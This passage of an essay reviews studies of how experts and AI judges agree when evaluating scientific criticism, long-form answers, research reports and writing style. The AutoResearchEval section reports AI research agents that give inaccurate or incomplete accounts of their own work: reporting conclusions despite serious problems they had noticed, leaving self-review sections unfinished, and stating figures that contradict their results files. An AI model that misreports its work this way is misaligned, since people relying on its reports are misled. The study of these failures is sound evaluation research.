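*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms and AI systems wrote the others. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated the significance of the correct criticisms on a three-level scale. For those that were at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

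One AI reviewer criticised a program that simulates molecules because it can fail if some of its stored molecular shapes are too similar. The reviewer reported triggering an error by running the relevant step on an extreme case, and a specialist can repeat that test. The reviewer also called the problem a "material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail". Specialists who had all seen the error could still disagree about this, because it depends on how reliable they expect such a program to be.

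Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. Their agreement was almost perfect on correctness and on evidence, but only moderate on significance. Part of the gap may arise because significance had three options and the other questions had two. Still, this is good evidence that experts find it easier to agree on whether a flaw exists than on how much it matters. The ratings on evidence also show that experts can agree on some matters of judgement, since "enough evidence" is not a precise standard.

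In practice, the questions of whether a criticism is correct and whether it is significant overlap somewhat. Kim and colleagues trace most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses, including a tendency to inflate minor issues. A scientist who thinks a criticism is exaggerated may call it incorrect instead of insignificant.

### HaluQuestQA

HaluQuestQA has 698 questions in seven fields. Each question has a popular answer from Reddit and one by an early version of GPT-4. Sachdeva and colleagues hired three young specialists per field, all with a degree in the subject. They marked about 1,800 flaws of five types and chose the better answer to each question, preferring GPT-4's about 81% of the time.

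Sachdeva and colleagues scored each answer by the share of its sentences without a given type of flaw or, for reference errors, the share of its references without one. Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored high on factuality and relevance and low on completeness and references. The completeness score is hard to interpret because a missing point isn't in any sentence. About 30% of the completeness marks covered several sentences, compared with 13% of the factuality marks, so one omission may lower a score more than one false claim.

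Some of the complaints about completeness are doubtful. One answer uses the band AC/DC to explain the difference between copyright and trademark. The expert objected that it omitted creative works other than music and lyrics, but a lay reader can see that this is partly wrong, because the answer later includes images, such as an album cover, among the things copyright covers. Another expert wanted more justification for the claim that electric heaters are 100% efficient. The answer already included the fact that they turn all the power they consume into heat, which many physicists would accept as the explanation.

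The "references" type combines flaws that a checker must treat very differently. It includes web links that GPT-4 invented, which anyone can test by opening them, and unhelpful examples and analogies, like the one about the letter. A low score doesn't show which of these flaws the answers contained.

The paper reports agreement only on which answer was better, for about 15% of the questions, and not on any of the five error types. Alpha ranged from 0.01 in physics, which is no better than chance, to 0.59 in law. But the physics figure comes from only about 14 questions, so a few different choices could have changed it considerably.

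### What experts value in a long answer

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), an earlier study, suggests that physicists are not unusually divided. Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in the same seven fields to compare pairs of answers, most of them from the same Reddit forum. The experts made 260 choices and wrote a paragraph to justify each.

| Field | Sachdeva and colleagues (alpha) | Xu and colleagues (kappa) |
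|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 0.20 | One expert |
| Economics | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Biology | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| History | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Technology | 0.53 | One expert |
| Law | 0.59 | One expert |

In one study, agreement was far lower in physics than in the other three comparable fields, but in the other study it was about the same in physics as in biology. Both samples are small. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has much more data, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science and technology, and 0.35 for the arts. The large gap between physics and law in HaluQuestQA may therefore reflect the particular experts and questions more than the fields.

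Xu and colleagues also compared the reasons given in 50 of the experts' justifications with those in 50 by crowd workers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was decisive 12 times for experts and six times for crowd workers. Crowd workers were more likely to base their decisions on conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without training. Ease of understanding was the most common decisive reason in both groups.

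The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The experts' justifications were about three times as long as the other group's, which gave them more room to mention any quality, and the two groups judged answers to different questions.

The experts' justifications include both factual mistakes and judgements about how much a point matters. One expert marked down an answer for implying that blood thinners break down clots, a claim that can be checked in a medical reference. Another preferred an answer about baldness because it covered environmental causes, such as exposure to the sun, as well as hormones. That expert also wrote that 95% of balding is due to an inherited condition. A different expert might accept that figure and see little value in covering environmental causes.

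### Experts who check research reports

Experts can also miss plain mistakes in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with the long, cited reports that AI systems write after searching for sources. They recruited PhD students who had published in their specialism. Each student wrote six research questions and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

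A quarter of the claims the students checked were hidden tests with known answers. To make the false ones, the researchers altered real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts must have accepted many of the planted errors. They might misjudge fewer than 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, because an expert who tends to trust a report will be right more often when more of it is true. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the test set's claims were unsupported.

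Huang and colleagues then let AI agents challenge the experts' labels, using a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An agent checks each claim and gives its own verdict.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it submits evidence and reasons.
3. The expert compares these with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

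Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The table below is calculated from figures in the paper that appear to describe the first round.

| Before the expert saw the agent's verdict | Share of hidden claims | Expert was right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 44.8% | 100% |
| Only the agent was right | 28.0% | 80% |
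| Only the expert was right | 16.1% | 83% |
| Both were wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The experts usually accepted a correct challenge and rejected a mistaken one. This is close to the test that *STORYSUMM* and the translation studies lacked, because the false proposals were plausible and the researchers knew the right answers. The results suggest that many of the experts' original errors were oversights they could recognise when shown better evidence. No expert corrected an error when the agent was also wrong.

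Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the experts saw the same claims several times and no comparison group rechecked them without an agent. About a month later, the experts saw how the researchers had made the hidden claims and agreed with 99.3% of the known answers. That supports the answer key, although confirming an error is much easier after seeing how someone planted it.

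A second expert may not help much if the subject is slightly outside their specialism. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that specialists in one area of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes in a neighbouring area. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people with less specific expertise deferred more often to a model's answer, while deep experts tended to see the differences as subjective.

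AI systems also miss serious errors in technical work. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined a key claim in a machine-learning paper. The best of five models, GPT-5, found 39.1% of these errors when allowed to name ten suspicious passages, though newer models may do better. The study deliberately left out limitations that weaken a paper without invalidating its claims, such as a lack of thorough experiments. A reader has to judge how much those limitations matter.

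### From "lacks depth" to a specific failure

Research reports can fail in ways that are hard to reduce to a single false sentence. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) lists 14 types of failure, developed from about 1,000 reports and grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. More than 39% of the failures were in generation, especially invented material that looked professional. More than 32% were in retrieval, such as a failure to combine evidence or check facts. Three experts tested drafts of the list on samples of the agents' work and discussed their differences for about five hours after each round.

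Lack of depth seems to be common too. An automated judge scored the reports for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and every system except Google's Gemini scored lowest on depth. But a writer can't tell from a low depth score what is missing. One expert may want more sources, a comparison of competing explanations or a closer look at one assumption, while another may think the report is deep enough for its purpose.

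A more specific complaint is often easier to check. Fei and colleagues list "superficial self-review" among their failure types. In one case, where the agent should have described the weakest point of its work, it left a note saying it would complete the section later. Anyone can confirm that this review is inadequate, but if the agent had written two thoughtful paragraphs, a specialist would have to decide whether they went far enough.

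AutoResearchEval, by Fei and colleagues, contains 800 records of agents attempting 100 research tasks. Each record includes the agent's code, data, logs and final report. Experts studied the records and listed 45 failure patterns. Three of them then labelled 50 records independently, refined the definitions and repeated the process. By the fifth round, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85.

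This shows that experts can learn to apply a long and fairly subtle list consistently, but other experts might not agree as well if they only read the definitions. If the three used the same 50 records in every round, they may also have remembered earlier discussions of particular cases.

Fei and colleagues found failures easier to settle when they left a trace in the files. In one example, the report lists the energy use of a trimmed neural network as about 596 picojoules, but the results file gives 1,191.4, the same as for the untrimmed network. A checker only has to compare the two figures. In another example, the agent's review of its own work mentions a small gap but doesn't address whether the agent borrowed its main thesis from a source. A specialist might reasonably judge that review good enough.

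The paper doesn't report agreement for each pattern, so the difference between these kinds of failure rests on the researchers' experience. The difference also has exceptions. The researchers treat patterns of shallow reasoning and weak self-checking as less certain, but this group includes the most common pattern overall, found in 82.5% of the records, in which an agent notices a serious problem and reports its conclusion anyway. One agent called its key comparison "partly circular" in its review but presented it without a warning in its conclusion. Anyone can confirm this by reading both passages, and an expert is needed only to decide how much the circularity matters.

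A judge also needs the right evidence. Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with the experts' labels. The judge that could open the files and run code agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75, while the one that read only the transcript of the agent's work reached 0.53. Access to the files clearly reveals some failures that would otherwise be hidden, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the judge with the files also had a detailed rubric and many steps to work through, while the other had to answer in a single step.

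### Why experts disagree

Suppose two network engineers disagree about which answer to the broadband question is better. One prefers the comparison with a letter. The other prefers GPT-4's answer, which mentions congestion and the equipment a customer needs. They could disagree for any of these reasons:

- **Error.** One engineer wrongly believes that addresses and other extra information take up almost no capacity.
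- **Different standards.** They agree on the facts, but one values a simple explanation of a single cause and the other wants all the main causes.
- **An unclear question.** One thinks the customer wants to know why the company guarantees only 900 megabits, and the other thinks the customer wants a faster connection.

Sachdeva et al. and Xu et al. both insist that disagreement among their experts is not a failure of the evaluation. Xu et al. attribute it to experts valuing qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding differently. This is plausible, and the written justifications partly support it. But neither study reports having experts exchange reasons and choose again, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds. *DeepFact*'s results suggest that some would have, at least where a choice depended on a specific fact.

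Unclear questions probably also explain some of the disagreement. According to the experts in HaluQuestQA, about 40% of the questions in technology and economics rest on a misconception. One expert may prefer an answer that corrects the misconception, while another prefers one that directly addresses what the person seems to need. The forum also calls for simple explanations without specifying how much the reader already knows. Physicians who marked health answers also disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context.

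To learn why two experts disagree, an evaluator could ask both for their reasons and evidence, then show each the other's. If one of them withdraws a claim after seeing a source, the disagreement came from an error. If they agree on the facts but still disagree about the answer, the evaluator can specify who the answer is for and ask again. If they then agree, the question was probably unclear. If they still disagree, they most likely have different standards, and a third expert's vote would not settle which standard is right.

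## Tone, style and overall quality

If two editors disagree about whether a paragraph sounds pompous, exchanging evidence won't help much, because all the evidence is in the paragraph and both have read it. They usually lack a shared standard for judging it. The same is true of disagreements about unnatural phrasing, wordiness, formulaic structure and whether a text is poor overall.

### Nineteen definitions of "slop"

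Shaib and colleagues collected definitions of "slop" from 19 experts to find the standard behind the complaint. Only 11 of the experts had met the word in connection with AI. The researchers merged overlapping labels for the experts' ideas, such as vagueness and low density. Irrelevance was the most common sign of slop, appearing in nine replies, followed by factual errors and repetition, in seven each. No sign appeared in as many as half of the replies, though experts might have accepted signs they didn't mention.

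Five copy-editors tested the labels on ten news articles and ten short answers. They disagreed mostly about terminology and method, such as whether "fluency" meant correct grammar or natural language, and whether to label every flaw or only the worst. The final list has seven labels, of which "tone" is a broad one that includes wordiness, needlessly difficult vocabulary, an unsuitable voice and unnatural language. The guide's example of unnatural language is "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", where most people would write that the puddle had dried up.

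Three of the editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, went on to the main task. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers. They first decided whether each text as a whole was slop, then marked and labelled spans.

| Label | AC1 | Kappa | Kappa, editors 1 and 2 only | Texts with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 31% |
| Bias | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 33% |
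| Density | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 49% |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 51% |
| Relevance | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Tone | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 71% |
| Structure | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 75% |

The last column appears to be the share of texts in which at least one editor used the label.

Shaib and colleagues prefer AC1 here because the editors used the labels at different rates, and they consider the four labels that score above 0.5 dependable. But AC1 tends to be high for anything rare, and the scores fall in exactly the order in which the labels become more common. So the first column alone can't show that editors agree more easily about facts than about tone. Kappa is low for every label.

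Much of the low kappa comes from the third editor, who marked about ten spans per text, while the other two marked five and three. Between those two, kappa ranges from 0.51 for factuality to 0.02 for tone. Kappa tends to be lower for rare labels, so rarity can't explain why factuality has the highest kappa. The results from these two editors are better evidence that tone is harder to judge, although they cover only 55 texts, and the editors used some labels on very few of them.

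The editors agreed least on whether a text was slop. Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, and AC1 was between 0.07 and 0.21. Yet they seemed to mark many of the same passages, with an overlap of 0.64 to 0.80. Editors 1 and 2 had the highest overlap but the lowest agreement on whether a text was slop.

The overlap figures are probably too high. The score counts a stretch of text as a perfect match when neither editor marked anything in it, and in a typical article of about 870 words, editor 1 marked only about six spans and editor 2 about four. Part of their 0.80 overlap must therefore come from paragraphs that neither of them marked.

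### Professional writers on the same fifty paragraphs

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) provides a better test of whether people agree on where a flaw is but not on what it is. The researchers had 18 writers with graduate training in creative writing edit 1,057 paragraphs by three language models, most of them fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits and gave each a category, such as cliché, purple prose or awkward word choice. An earlier group of eight writers had invented about 50 categories, which the researchers merged into seven. All eight had complained of clichés and needless explanation.

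Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On average, 57% of the text that one writer marked was also marked by another, but only 23% was marked with the same category. So when two writers marked the same words, they chose the same category roughly 40% of the time. If they had picked categories at random, in the proportions used across the whole collection, about 20% would have matched. Some of the 57% is probably due to chance too, since the writers made six to nine edits in paragraphs of about 200 words.

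In one paragraph, all three writers objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it needless explanation. One shortened it, one replaced it with a different image and one deleted it. Chakrabarty and colleagues think both labels are right, because a worn-out image often repeats what readers have already understood. As with the wrong score in a match report, people who choose different labels may still agree that something is wrong.

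The writers were much further apart when they scored quality from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. They mostly scored different paragraphs, but each scored dozens in shuffled order, so the gap is probably due mainly to how strict each writer was.

The writers agreed somewhat more when they ranked versions of the same paragraph. Twelve writers compared the machine's original with a version edited by another writer and one edited by a language model. The writer-edited version came first in 65% of the rankings, and the original came last in 60%. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match, was 0.505. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but three people ranking at random would average about 0.33. The writers shared a general preference but often disagreed about individual paragraphs.

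### Counting a feature and calling it a fault

A program can measure many of the features that readers complain about, as it can with repeated words.

| Complaint | What a program can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | Words, sentences and paragraphs | How much the reader wanted to know |
| Repetitive | How far the text shrinks when a program compresses it | Whether the repetition helps |
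| Formulaic | Recurring grammatical patterns | Whether the pattern suits the genre |
| Too difficult | Length of words and sentences | Who the reader is |

One measure of difficulty is the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

$$0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+100\times\frac{\text{long words}}{\text{words}}\right).$$

Long words are, with a few exceptions, those of three or more syllables. A 100-word passage that averages 20 words per sentence and contains ten long words scores 0.4 × (20 + 10) = 12. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but it rates "banana" as harder than "quark". A score of 12 might also be fine for a newspaper but too high for a children's leaflet.

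Professional writers edit some instances of a pattern typical of machine text and leave others alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues found grammatical patterns that were common in the machine paragraphs they studied and absent from the human ones. The writers edited phrases built like "a sense of wonder and" 54% of the time and phrases built like "the weight of past grievances" 27% of the time. A program that flagged every instance would often flag text that a professional chose to keep.

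Readers can also see the same feature and value it differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models compare pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, such as detail and clarity. Two of their datasets came with preferred answers already labelled. The preferred answer tended to be the wordier one in one dataset and the less wordy one in the other.

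Simple measurements also predict the overall verdict poorly. Shaib and colleagues used them to predict which texts the editors had called slop. The best set of features, based on grammar, scored 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. No formula could do very well, because the editors' verdicts conflicted.

When a count matters, a program should do the counting. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four language models repeatedly checked whether short documents met limits such as 200 words. Each model gave a document the same verdict almost every time, but the word counts it gave as its reason kept changing.

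### Three accounts of lasting disagreement

Careful readers continue to disagree about style. This may be because they have no shared standard, because there are several standards that depend on audience and genre, or because they have not yet learned to apply a shared standard in the same way.

The writers preferred edited paragraphs too often for readers to have nothing in common, although the editors' near-chance agreement on slop seems to support the first account. Cao and colleagues also found that people agree more about an answer's attributes than about which answer is better. When seven people compared answers in 21 cases where the models had disagreed, pairs of them chose the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed 92.8% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute.

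This is a small, hand-picked set of cases, but the models showed the same pattern on 11,524 pairs of answers. Agreement was 49.8% on which answer was better and 84.3% on attributes such as specificity and insight. Only the second figure is informative, because the researchers chose pairs where the models disagreed about the better answer. In one pair about home workouts, 19 models split 11 to 8 over which answer was better. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the other more insightful.

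These results suggest that readers often notice the same things but weight them differently. Different weighting can't explain all the disagreement, because the models agreed much less on some attributes that mattered a lot to the result. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disputes about which answer is better are therefore partly disputes about facts, which evidence could settle.

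Several of the findings fit the account based on audience and genre. In the slop study, problems with tone, coherence, density, relevance and bias were associated with a verdict of slop in news articles, while factual and structural problems were associated with that verdict in short answers. Length may partly explain this, because a 55-word answer has little room for a tiresome tone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automated judges came closest to human raters on qualities a reader can see in the text, such as wordiness. They did worse where the raters seemed to rely on an unstated standard, such as how an essay compared with those of other language learners.

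Genre is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because editors also disagreed when only news articles were considered. Kappa on the overall verdict rose to 0.29 for one pair of editors but was −0.15 for another. News is a broad genre, and the editors may have imagined different readers for the same article, but their priorities also seem to have differed. One editor's verdicts were associated with problems of density, relevance, factuality and bias, another's only with density, and the third's with no single label.

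It is harder to tell whether training helps. The editors had long careers and had taken part in three rounds of guided discussion, yet kappa was below 0.2 for every label. Shaib and colleagues don't report agreement before the discussions, so it may have risen from an even lower level. Training can give readers a shared meaning for a word like "fluency", which caused much of the trouble in the pilot. Detailed rules can also help, as a flowchart seems to have done for judgements of political neutrality in *NewsBench*. But readers who follow a flowchart are applying its standard, and they may return to their own afterwards.

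This evidence suggests that readers disagree more because they value different things than because they lack training or have no common ground at all. A stronger test would tell readers who the audience is, train half of them and have everyone judge new texts. If the trained readers agreed with each other no more than the untrained readers did, the case for training would be much weaker.

### Model judges on objective and subjective criteria

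Language models can apply one description of good style to thousands of texts, but their judgments did not match the editors' in the slop study. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their agreement with the editors, measured by kappa, was close to zero. The editors agreed with each other about as little, so the models were more lenient but not necessarily wrong.

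Models tend to agree with each other more on objective criteria, but not always. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five models from three companies. On summaries from SummEval, their agreement (alpha) was 0.76 for consistency with the article, 0.61 for coherence, 0.47 for relevance and 0.34 for fluency. The models agreed least on fluency, although SummEval's human experts had agreed well on it. On chat replies from another collection, the models reached 0.77 for how natural a reply sounded, almost the same as for whether it used the facts supplied. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the more expected pattern, with higher agreement on whether a model had refused a request than on cultural sensitivity.

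Shergadwala found that repeated runs of the same model gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, on both objective criteria and subjective ones such as an empathetic tone. This consistency does not show that the verdicts are right, because a model that applied the same unusual standard of empathy every time could score just as high.

Agreement among models is a poor guide to agreement with people, particularly on subjective criteria. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models and three people rated the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

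| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Absence of invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Natural, acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

When judging whether language was acceptable, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but a model and a person agreed only 58% as well as two people did. For task quality, the figure was 88%. The models seem to share a preference that people don't, perhaps because companies train them on similar text by similar methods. Adding more models to the panel would only make that shared preference look more certain.

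*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from earlier studies, that well-prompted models match human agreement even in subjective areas. Such comparisons can overrate a model if it is compared with the average of several people while each person is compared with only one other. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the models with the average of all three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which would have put the models above the human level of 0.47.

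The same effect appears in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.16. The fairer comparison is with one expert's correlation with the average of the other 15, which would be about 0.34 by a standard formula. The model's correlation is still higher, but the result seems to be based on about ten items. An older study cited by the optimists compared both GPT-4 and individual people with the consensus, and GPT-4 matched it more often. So models may well do better on some subjective tasks than they did on these Indian-language answers.

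Clearer instructions can increase agreement among models without increasing their agreement with people. Han and Kim identified the parts of each rubric that caused the most disagreement among their five models and had one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts. On SummEval, agreement among the models rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their correlation with the experts' ratings stayed at about 0.50. Claude had to choose one meaning for each unclear phrase without information about which meaning the experts had in mind.

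This is a problem for studies that use models to create the answer key. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, took the majority verdict of three models as the correct label for whether an answer met a criterion. That may be good enough for checking whether an answer names a particular drug, but when the criterion is a warm tone, the majority may only reflect what the three models have in common.
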